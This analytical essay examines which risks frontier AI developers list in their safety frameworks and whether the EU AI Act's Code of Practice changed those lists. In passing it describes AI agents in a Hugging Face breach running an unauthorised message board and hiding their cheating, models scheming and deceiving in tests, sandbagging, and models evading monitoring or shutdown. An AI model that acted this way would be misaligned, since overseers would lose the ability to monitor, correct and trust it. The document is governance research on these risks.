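There is also little public evidence of how developers have applied the procedure, since the full Model Reports go to the AI Office. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford report, compares the safety measures in a draft of the Code with companies' own documents. For most of the measures, documents from at least five companies contained relevant passages. But the report is explicitly not a judgement about compliance, and a passage about assessing risks in general does not show that a company has looked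 for risks beyond those it already tracked.

The remaining way to add a fifth required risk is to change the Code. The chairs recommended reviewing the Chapter regularly, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other interested parties. A two-year interval would put the first review around July 2027. The chairs also wanted a way to make emergency updates that take effect immediately in very rare cases.

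Under Article 56(8) of the EU AI Act, the AI Office must "as appropriate" encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, particularly in light of emerging standards. That paragraph sets no date and gives the Office no power to add a risk on its own. The amended version of Article 56, reproduced by Holistic AI, also requires the Commission to monitor regularly whether codes achieve their objectives. If most signatories reported only the four specified risks, the Commission could treat that as evidence that the procedure for finding further risks was not working and ask for a revision. The Code would still be voluntary, so companies would decide whether to accept a longer list.

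## Which developers signed and what their frameworks listed before and after

The AI Office can question a developer that leaves out a risk, but the developer decides which risks go on its list. To find out whether the Code widened those lists, we have to compare the developers' safety frameworks from before July 2025 with those published since.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. Six develop models at or near the frontier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other fifteen are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so the Commission mentions it separately.

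According to Euronews, the Commission said on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. A year later the list was four or five companies shorter, depending on whether the 26 included xAI. The Commission gives no reason for the drop. It warns that new signatures may take time to appear, but such a delay would not explain why companies left the list.

Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties. DeepSeek, whose R1 model critics of the third draft had used as an example, is also not on the list of signatories.

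A company that signs the whole Code doesn't necessarily have to assess systemic risks, and the Commission's list doesn't show which signatories have a model that the Act classes as having systemic risk. Most of the fifteen smaller companies probably don't have one. Seven signatories, counting xAI, have frontier models, which is within the chairs' estimate of 5 to 15 providers.

### What a signatory has to publish

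The AI Office sees more of each framework than the public does. Under Measure 1.4 of the Chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory must give the Office unredacted access to its framework and every update within five business days of confirming each.

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish a summarised version of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary if all of its models count as "similarly safe or safer" models. The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the first judgement.

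A company could give the AI Office some of the most useful parts of its framework, such as the safeguards planned for each risk tier, and leave them out of the public summary. A risk missing from a public document may therefore still appear in the private one, which matters for any comparison of risk lists.

Each update must include a changelog with the date, a version number, and an explanation of what changed and why. If a company dropped a risk, the AI Office would have the reason in writing, but the public would see it only if the company published it.

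California's law gives outsiders a firmer guarantee than the EU rules of seeing a developer's list of risks. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use internally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

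### The lists before and after

The table maps the frontier signatories' frameworks to the Code's four risks. The entries before July 2025 are each company's last framework before the Code, plus OpenAI's first one, which explains a later change. "Named" means the company lists the risk but sets no tier for it.

| Developer and framework | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Further risks |
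|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Tracked | Tracked, as model autonomy | Tracked | Tracked, as persuasion | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Tracked, biological and chemical only | Tracked, as AI self-improvement | Tracked | Not included | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tracked, but nuclear and radiological only named | Tracked, with mostly exploratory tiers | Tracked | Named | None |
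| Google, Frontier Safety Framework version 2, February 2025 | Tracked | Tracked, as automated AI research and deceptive alignment | Tracked | Not included | None |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework version 3, September 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 2.2, May 2025 | Tracked | Tracked, as AI research and development | Under investigation | Not included | None |
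| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Tracked | Tracked, as advanced autonomy | Tracked | Not included | None |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Tracked | Tracked, as automated AI research | Tracked | Not included | None |
| xAI, draft Risk Management Framework, February 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Not included | None |

Mistral has no row because it had not published a comparable framework when the Code came out.

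The rows for Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI cover only frameworks from before the Code, so they don't show whether any of these companies has since made manipulation a tracked category. The comparison is complete only for OpenAI, and for Google it covers one revision.

Just before the Code was published, all six developers with a framework were tracking weapons risks and some form of runaway or autonomous AI, and five were also tracking cyber-attacks. Those five therefore already covered, at least in outline, three of the four risks the Code required. None of the six was tracking the fourth, manipulation.

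The companies used different names for loss of control. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" and Amazon's "automated AI research" describe model capabilities, while the Code defines the risk as people losing the ability to control a model. A developer could therefore have a good threshold for automated AI research and yet not cover a model with fairly ordinary capabilities that hides its behaviour from its supervisors.

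Anthropic explained in its policy that it had left manipulation out because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it, though it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models. Hugging Face had made a similar objection to the drafts.

Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its framework, two months after the Code was published. A model would reach the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The Code's definition is similar and also covers both beliefs and behaviour. Google's capability threshold makes harmful manipulation a tracked category in the full sense.

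### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's list is the most informative because manipulation has been on it, off it and partly back on it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed four tracked risks: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI had graded thresholds for persuasion about a year before the chairs wrote their first draft.

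OpenAI dropped persuasion risks from its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, between the third draft of the Code and the final text. The framework's second version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion through other means, including its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

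This is a defensible way to handle some of the risk, because a company that runs its own chatbot can see an influence operation in its logs and ban the accounts. But these measures work only after release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that crossed the threshold for a tracked risk could be held back before release, and OpenAI gave up that check when it stopped tracking persuasion.

In the same update, OpenAI created "Research Categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. They were long-range autonomy, sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI didn't put persuasion there either. Several of the Research Categories are part of the Code's definition of loss of control, so in April 2025 OpenAI had tiers for only one part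 of that risk, self-improvement.

Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts were split over the update. Some praised its clearer categories and greater emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication and the evasion of safeguards. Others, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, were concerned. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk.

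OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, when its framework did not list manipulation. On 28 May 2026, two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, it published a separate document for its legal obligations. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific laws.

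OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI must have under the Code. It lists the same four categories of systemic risk as the Code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI now has two lists of risks. The one written for regulators includes manipulation, but the one the company describes as its own, in the Preparedness Framework, did not as of April 2025. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. Responsibility for them also differs in part. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider for the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk under the framework written for regulators.

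OpenAI described how its practices fit the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. It presented the two frameworks as working together and used cybersecurity as its main example, including a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its strongest cyber models. It didn't mention manipulation, but it said that it had endorsed a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content, and was extending its labels and watermarks from images to audio. Labels could help people recognise some deceptive material, but they do little about a chatbot that persuades someone in a long private conversation.

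### How closely OpenAI follows the Code's definitions

A developer can use the Code's name for a risk but define it more narrowly. OpenAI hardly changed the Code's wording for cyber offence and CBRN, though. It copied the test of whether a model lowers barriers or increases impact, and kept "accidents" in the CBRN definition.

OpenAI changed the Code's definition of manipulation more. Its version refers only to behaviour, not beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. It omits the Code's references to high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting, long conversations and the exploitation of protected characteristics. It is quite close to the definition in the chairs' second draft.

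The examples aren't exhaustive, so OpenAI could still treat a model that deceives one central banker as a manipulation risk. But staff who design tests will probably begin with the examples, which all describe mass campaigns. Monitoring after release also works best on mass campaigns, because they leave traces across many accounts.

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines European and American law. It begins like the Code's, but also covers a model that evades the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The Code has no equivalent list of crimes. OpenAI later lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception and self-improvement, but omits self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, which the Code includes.

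OpenAI's definition covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but mainly through its clause on evading a developer's controls, which resembles the Code. The agents' unauthorised message board and their attempts to hide cheating fit that clause much better than the four crimes. Breaking into a company's computers isn't one of those crimes, though taking data might count as theft.

### Naming a risk and setting tiers for it

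For the four specified risks, naming isn't enough, because Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

| Risk | Tiers that OpenAI published in May 2026 | What the highest tier describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction |
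| CBRN | Three | Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process for a biological one without human help |
| Loss of control | Three, "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement | Outperforming the best human experts on most complex projects while evading reliable monitoring |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Not applicable |

#### Harmful manipulation

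OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" because the risk area is new. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for this one. It thinks monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than evaluating the model beforehand.

On the public evidence, OpenAI's approach to manipulation falls short of the Code, which requires tiers, evaluations and an estimate of probability and severity for this risk too, as well as monitoring after release. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version with a provisional tier, but this is unlikely because it has publicly described its approach as still in the "early stages".

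OpenAI has two arguments. The Chapter's recitals encourage recognition of alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety, so a company could argue that monitoring protects people better than a test does. It would have to demonstrate this, and OpenAI's framework does not. The other argument is that nobody else has a good tier for manipulation either. METR's example framework gives sample tiers for the other three risks, but its section on manipulation opens with a note that a measurable tier "should be defined".

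That second argument has weakened since 2025. Google has set a threshold, and the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest how a developer could set a provisional tier, for example by how far a model moves opinions compared with a skilled human. The tier would be crude, but so are the tiers OpenAI has published for loss of control.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had four levels for persuasion. In 2026 the company named the risk again but set no tier for it, so in that respect it has done less about persuasion than it did in 2023.

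#### Nuclear and radiological risks

OpenAI adopted the Code's full CBRN definition, but the tiers in its framework mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI argues that anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon faces great physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It plans further research and work with national security experts.

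This is a reasonable explanation, and METR left both risks out of its sample tier too. The Code's definition still covers all four kinds of material, and a signatory could meet this part of the requirement in other ways, such as the proxy evaluations for classified materials mentioned in Measure 3.2. In April 2025 OpenAI classed nuclear and radiological capabilities as a research topic without tiers. A year later the Code included them in a named systemic risk, but OpenAI still had no tier for them.

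#### Whether the tiers are measurable

Even where OpenAI has tiers, outsiders would find them hard to apply. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Experts could disagree about what either phrase means. OpenAI says it runs tests with predetermined scores that indicate a model may have reached a tier, but it doesn't list those scores in the framework.

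METR's sample shows that a cyber tier can be more exact. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is easy to check, although a company might find that the threshold doesn't match the real danger well. METR also pairs each tier with safeguards required before the company develops or releases a model at that level, such as identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI describes its safeguards in general terms and doesn't assign them to tiers or estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Measure 1.1 requires both the assignment and the estimate, so the version that the AI Office receives should include them.

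OpenAI's second CBRN tier covers meaningful help for novices compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so the tier doesn't become easier to avoid as public tools improve. The first cyber tier, however, partly describes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which get better every year.

#### When a model reaches the top tier

OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The "critical" level in the Preparedness Framework has essentially the same description as the third and highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework. If Astra is at that level, OpenAI would have to write a fourth tier to comply with Measure 4.1, which requires an unreached tier.

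Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and suspended many research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% more computation and made it compulsory for its most capable training runs.

OpenAI has also said that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 list may not last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage (research, internal use and public release) and not by category of risk. OpenAI aims to contain models in isolated environments during research, and to test their alignment and watch their behaviour closely during internal use. Most of this concerns loss of control, the risk for which its published tiers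 are still mostly exploratory.

### The assessment of twelve frameworks

OpenAI's gap between naming a risk and defining it is common in the industry. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, including Code signatories such as Anthropic and Cohere. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

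Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies were already doing much of what the assessors wanted, though no single company did all of it.

The results differ a lot between the four parts of the assessment:

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Score for combining every company's best practice |
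|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The part on analysis and evaluation covers the limits a company sets on acceptable risk and the thresholds that put those limits into practice. It is the weakest part even when the assessors combine the best practices of all twelve companies. A developer can improve its governance by copying a competitor, but there is little good practice on risk tiers to copy. This shortage makes OpenAI's trouble with manipulation easier to understand, but it doesn't change what the Code requires.

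Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to define thresholds in pairs, one for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, and one for the protection, such as how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. If a model reaches the first, the company has to reach the second or stop. Most companies did not make such firm promises. They used subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable" for the risks they would tolerate, and every company scored below 25% on defining that tolerance. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

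The assessors also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is a milder case, because the company announced it and said how it would handle the risk instead. In its new framework, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update. If it does, outsiders will at least be able to see when it removes a risk or a tier.

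These scores have limits. The assessors judged written commitments, so a company with careful practices but a short document would score badly. They checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the model framework from which they drew their criteria, so the assessment partly measures how far companies agree with SaferAI. The assessors also say that low scores may be natural in a young field. I find the comparisons between parts more useful than the overall percentages.

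The scores fit the findings of the Oxford report *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which Stelling and Campos had also worked on. Companies had usually written something about each subject, but the assessors often found that it committed them to very little.

### Whether anyone has added a fifth risk

No framework in the table lists a risk clearly outside the Code's four. Google's categories for automated AI research and deceptive alignment fit within loss of control. Before the Code, no frontier signatory tracked discrimination, privacy, non-consensual sexual images or concentration of power, and neither OpenAI nor Google added any of these in the later versions of their frameworks.

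OpenAI's method of looking for risks makes such an addition unlikely. OpenAI defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" rather than starting from the Code's five types of risk. Its example is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses. OpenAI says this definition "currently" covers the four categories, which leaves room for more.

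A harm like biased hiring is unlikely to meet that definition, because it comes from many small decisions rather than one incident and kills nobody. OpenAI says the illustration is only part of the definition, and it uses research, expert advice and Commission guidance to evaluate whether its models create a risk of severe harm. But it never mentions fundamental rights in the document, and it doesn't list any risks it considered and rejected. Measure 10.2 doesn't require it to publish such a list.

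The twelve-company assessment points the same way. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unrecognised risks. They concentrated on categories they had defined in advance, such as CBRN and cyber-attacks, and had no process for noticing new threats. The assessors looked mainly for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected dangers, whereas discrimination is a well-known risk. But a company without a process for finding new risks is also unlikely to reconsider the familiar ones it has left out.

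The AI Office can compare the full frameworks of all the frontier signatories and see whether any of them includes a fifth risk, whereas outside researchers can see only what the companies choose to publish.

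## Whether the Code caused the changes

The Code's effect can be seen only in risks that developers were not already tracking. That rules out CBRN and nearly rules out cyber offence, which most frontier signatories' frameworks covered before July 2025. Harmful manipulation is a useful test because none of them tracked it then. Loss of control is a partial test because most of their thresholds left out parts of the Code's definition, such as people losing the ability to correct or shut down a model.

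### The reasons developers gave

Developers rarely explain their lists of risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed gave no reason for leaving a risk out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% on this point. The three companies that have added manipulation since July 2025 did give some explanation for adding it.

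Google made the most complete change and did not credit the Code. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the new manipulation threshold built on Google's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. They also mentioned "evolving best practices", which could include the Code. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said Google would "continue to track this capability", which suggests that the work began before manipulation appeared in the framework. In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) had already said it expected to add thresholds in other risk domains.

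However, Google probably had the Code's definition of loss of control in mind when it wrote the update. Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" what the models do. The Code, published ten weeks earlier, uses the same three verbs in the same order. The Code can't explain all of Google's work on the subject, though, because the company's February 2025 framework already covered deceptive alignment, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) records.

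The evidence is clearer for OpenAI. It brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI says it designed to meet the baseline requirements of California's law and the Code. Its definition of manipulation begins with the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which is the Code's phrase rather than Google's.

Anthropic published a similar document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. The announcement listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. A page updated on 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, gives the same list plus harmful manipulation. The framework may have covered manipulation from the start, since the December announcement was a summary aimed at California's law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary, has no threshold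 for manipulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic included manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators but not in their own policies. If they had added it because they had become more worried about it, they would probably have added it there too.

Other signatories were slower. xAI published its framework on 20 August 2025, after signing the Safety and Security Chapter, but the framework did not cover manipulation. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the risks in twelve companies' frameworks and listed no manipulation risk for Microsoft or Amazon either. These companies may have been waiting for enforcement to begin, or may have covered manipulation in documents that only the AI Office sees. But five months after the Code's publication, signing it had not visibly changed most signatories' lists.

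### Seoul, California and New York

Other commitments and laws could have caused the same changes. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, and four more joined them later. The next summit was held in Paris in February 2025, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI all published a framework or a draft that month.

The Seoul commitments are a good explanation of why so many frameworks existed before the Code. But they left each company to choose its own risks, so they don't explain well why a company added manipulation more than a year later. Stelling and colleagues also name six companies, including Mistral, that had made the commitments but not published a framework.

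California's SB 53 is a stronger rival explanation because it is binding. According to METR, it applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations. It has stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the risks listed in each text.

| Text | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
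|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Expert-level help with a weapon | Cyber-attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | A model that evades its developer's or user's control, or commits certain serious crimes without oversight | Not named |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Creation or use of a weapon | Only as a crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention | Only as such a crime | Not named |
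| The Code, July 2025 | Named | Named | Named | Named |

Neither American law names manipulation, so neither easily explains why OpenAI and Anthropic listed it. Google added its manipulation threshold a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

SB 53 may still have helped, because it always requires large developers to publish a framework, while the Code does not always do so. A company already writing a public document for California could easily include manipulation, the EU's fourth risk, as OpenAI did. Without SB 53, manipulation might have appeared only in documents sent to the AI Office.

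The American law, SB 53, is a much better explanation for the changes on loss of control. The clause on evading control and the list of crimes in OpenAI's definition both come from SB 53. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement, which presented its framework as a response to SB 53, already included loss of control. The effects of the two laws cannot be separated for changes after September 2025. Google's change is the only fairly clean evidence about the Code, because it came before SB 53 became law.

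### New capabilities and copying

Developers might also have changed their lists because their models had changed. This explanation fits loss of control reasonably well, because some models had already shown in tests before September 2025 that they could scheme and deceive. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, Google's April 2026 update introduced lower thresholds for "significant" harm as well as severe harm. One applies when a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out that it could undermine human control. The Code does not require this threshold, but a developer whose models were getting better at hiding their behaviour would have good reason to add it.

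There is less evidence that capabilities drove the changes on manipulation. Google cited its research on how AI manipulates people, and OpenAI called manipulation a new risk area. Neither said its own models had become more manipulative, though both may have had unpublished results.

When companies already tracked a risk, better models led them to change their safeguards more than their lists of risks. METR's example framework notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because their models might have reached a threshold for biological risk, which their lists already included.

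Copying between companies is easier to document. Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023, and the company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. A footnote in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's April 2025 update, and a METR page on the Seoul commitments. Such copying helps to explain why so many lists include weapons, cyber-attacks and automated AI research.

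Copying its closest competitors doesn't explain why Google added manipulation, because OpenAI dropped persuasion in the update cited in the footnote and no other frontier signatory was tracking it. OpenAI and Anthropic could have copied Google later, but the Code is the more likely source because OpenAI used the Code's wording.

### Companies that did not sign

If the Code caused the changes, companies that refused to sign it should have changed less. METR's December 2025 comparison covers five of these companies. The last row draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025), which compares eight developers.

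| Developer outside the Code | Risks in its framework |
|---|---|
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Magic, an American start-up | Cyber offence; AI research and development; autonomous replication; help with biological weapons |
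| Naver, a South Korean internet company | Loss of control; misuse, such as for biochemical weapons |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No published framework |

Meta's list fits the view that the Code caused the changes. Meta issued version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and four days before announcing that it would not sign. In METR's comparison, Meta covered neither manipulation nor loss of control, the two risks on which signatories' lists changed most.

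The three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), are less useful for comparison because they have no public frameworks. Without published lists, there is no growth to measure, and their internal lists could be long or short. Their reasons for not publishing frameworks probably have little to do with the EU. DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined the Seoul commitments. Z.ai joined but did not publish a framework, and neither did two other Chinese developers that joined, MiniMax and 01.AI.

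NVIDIA is the surprising case because it listed manipulation without signing the Code. Its four risks closely match four of the six in the Code's first draft, including large-scale discrimination. METR (2025) described NVIDIA's framework in March 2025, so the framework came after at most three drafts and before the final text. NVIDIA may have borrowed from the first or second draft. If so, the drafting influenced its list, and the list doesn't show what a company would have done without the Code.

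Cohere, which did sign, had an unusual list too. METR's table lists child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination among the risks in Cohere's framework, which also dates from before the final Code. Cohere left out radiological and nuclear risks and autonomous replication because it considered research on whether they would lead to real harm still immature. The companies that named discrimination therefore did so while the Code's drafts were weakening that duty, or before they had weakened it, so neither list can be an effect of the final text.

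#### What so few companies can prove

Even if all six frontier signatories with frameworks had added manipulation and Meta, the closest comparable company outside the Code, had not, this would be weak evidence that the Code caused the changes. If signing made no difference and exactly one of the seven companies was going to leave manipulation out, the chance that it would be Meta is one in seven, or about 14%. Researchers usually want a chance below 5% before they treat a pattern as more than luck. The actual pattern was less clear, since xAI signed but didn't add manipulation to its August 2025 list.

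A bigger problem than chance is that companies chose whether to sign, so those that signed may already have been more willing to assess risks such as manipulation. Meta's refusal and its short list could both come from the same reluctance to accept outside rules. Studying more companies would not fix this unless researchers could separate the decision to sign from the attitudes behind it.

The comparison can still rule out some strong claims. NVIDIA lists manipulation without having signed the Code, and xAI's case shows that signing doesn't quickly lead every company to list it. The strongest evidence for an effect comes from comparing documents within OpenAI and within Anthropic, since each company has one document shaped by the law and another of its own.

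### Influence from the frameworks to the Code

The Code may resemble companies' frameworks because its drafters learned from them. One of the drafters' published criteria for choosing risks was whether developers or others already had an established practice of assessing those risks. Anthropic says that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It has also claimed that the policy's principles helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code.

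Anthropic benefits from being seen as the model for three laws, but the dates support that claim. It published its policy 14 months before the Code's first draft, and both link capability thresholds to safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) more modestly describes proposals such as the Code as building "indirectly" on companies' frameworks and on older risk management standards, and notes that these proposals often leave the connection implicit.

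OpenAI was tracking persuasion before the drafting began, so its framework was one possible source for the Code's entry on manipulation. After dropping the category, OpenAI listed manipulation again in a document it wrote partly for the Code. If the framework influenced the Code and the Code then influenced OpenAI, the Code made it harder for the company to abandon a risk it had already been tracking.

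Anthropic shows signs of the same effect. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but the thresholds in the current policy cover only chemical and biological ones, according to Anthropic. They also exclude cyber-attacks, which the company says it assesses separately. Its compliance framework, however, covers cyber offence and the full CBRN category. California's law also names these risks, so their inclusion in the framework can't be attributed to the Code alone.

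This may turn out to be the more important effect. Developers can revise their own frameworks whenever they like, and most will sometimes want to drop a risk that is expensive or difficult to assess. They can still do so in their own policies, but a signatory that dropped one of the four risks from its Safety and Security Framework would break a commitment to the AI Office.

### Indirect influence

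The Code can also influence companies through documents that other organisations base on it. METR has published three versions of its example framework. The earliest used the Code's third draft, the August 2025 version used the final text, and the November 2025 revision added California's requirements. All three include the same four risks, so a company that followed any version would adopt the Code's list whether or not it had signed the Code.

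METR made this easy by putting the template in the public domain and releasing the earliest version in French and simplified Chinese as well as English. The November version marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither, so a company that only has to follow Californian law can see what it could leave out. METR also says the template is not what it would recommend if there were no legal requirements.

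The revision moved the search for further risks closer to the Act's definition. The August version named examples such as freedom of expression and concentration of power. The November version removed the examples and added a condition about whether a risk can spread across the value chain. A company using the newer template would have fewer prompts to consider a fifth risk.

It is hard to show that anyone has used METR's template. The earliest version has a tier for a model whose "situational awareness and stealth" let it undermine human control while avoiding detection. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control and Google's April 2026 threshold combine the same ideas. But METR may have taken the idea from Google, which had covered deceptive alignment two months before METR published the template. OpenAI acknowledges METR's earlier proposal for responsible scaling policies, which predates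 the Code, but doesn't mention the template.

If companies did rely on the template, its lack of a tier for manipulation might help explain why that risk remains the least developed of the four.

The Code may also influence developers through rankings. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' safety practices, including risk governance, with each other and with the Code's measures. Five of the eight had frameworks. The comparison included Meta and the three Chinese companies, none of which signed the Code. The chairs hoped the Code would spread beyond its signatories, and called the Safety and Security Chapter "a starting point for global standards". So far, there is no evidence that a Chinese developer has responded by publishing a list.

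Indirect influence makes the Code's effect harder to measure. If Meta, which did not sign the Code, added manipulation to the risks it covers because of a template or ranking influenced by the Code, the gap between signatories and non-signatories would shrink. Comparing the two groups would then understate the Code's effect.

### What evidence would settle the question

The changelogs that signatories must give the AI Office probably already contain good evidence. If Google wrote in its changelog that it added a manipulation threshold to comply with the Code, that would establish why it made the change. But Google might prefer to credit its own research, so drafts and internal messages from before July 2025 would be more reliable evidence of whether it had already planned to add the threshold.

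Mistral would be the clearest test. It promised at Seoul to publish a framework, hadn't done so when the Code appeared, and then signed the Code. If its first framework covers manipulation and uses the Code's definitions, neither the Seoul commitments nor its own earlier practice can explain that. Its reasons for signing might still explain it, or it might have copied a competitor, but there would be far fewer possible explanations.

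Researchers could also compare Meta with the American signatories using only frameworks written since January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. Meta's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, so if its models also pass the compute threshold, Meta and the signatories would have the same Californian duties. SB 53, the strongest competing legal explanation, then could not account for any remaining difference on manipulation. Meta's choice not to sign would still complicate the comparison.

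A change to the Code would let researchers test its influence over time. If a future review added large-scale discrimination, for example, they could check whether signatories listed it soon afterwards and whether companies outside the Code did the same. They should record every company's list before the first draft of the revision appears, because NVIDIA's list suggests that companies may respond to drafts. A review that removed manipulation would be even more informative, because signatories would then have to decide whether to keep it.

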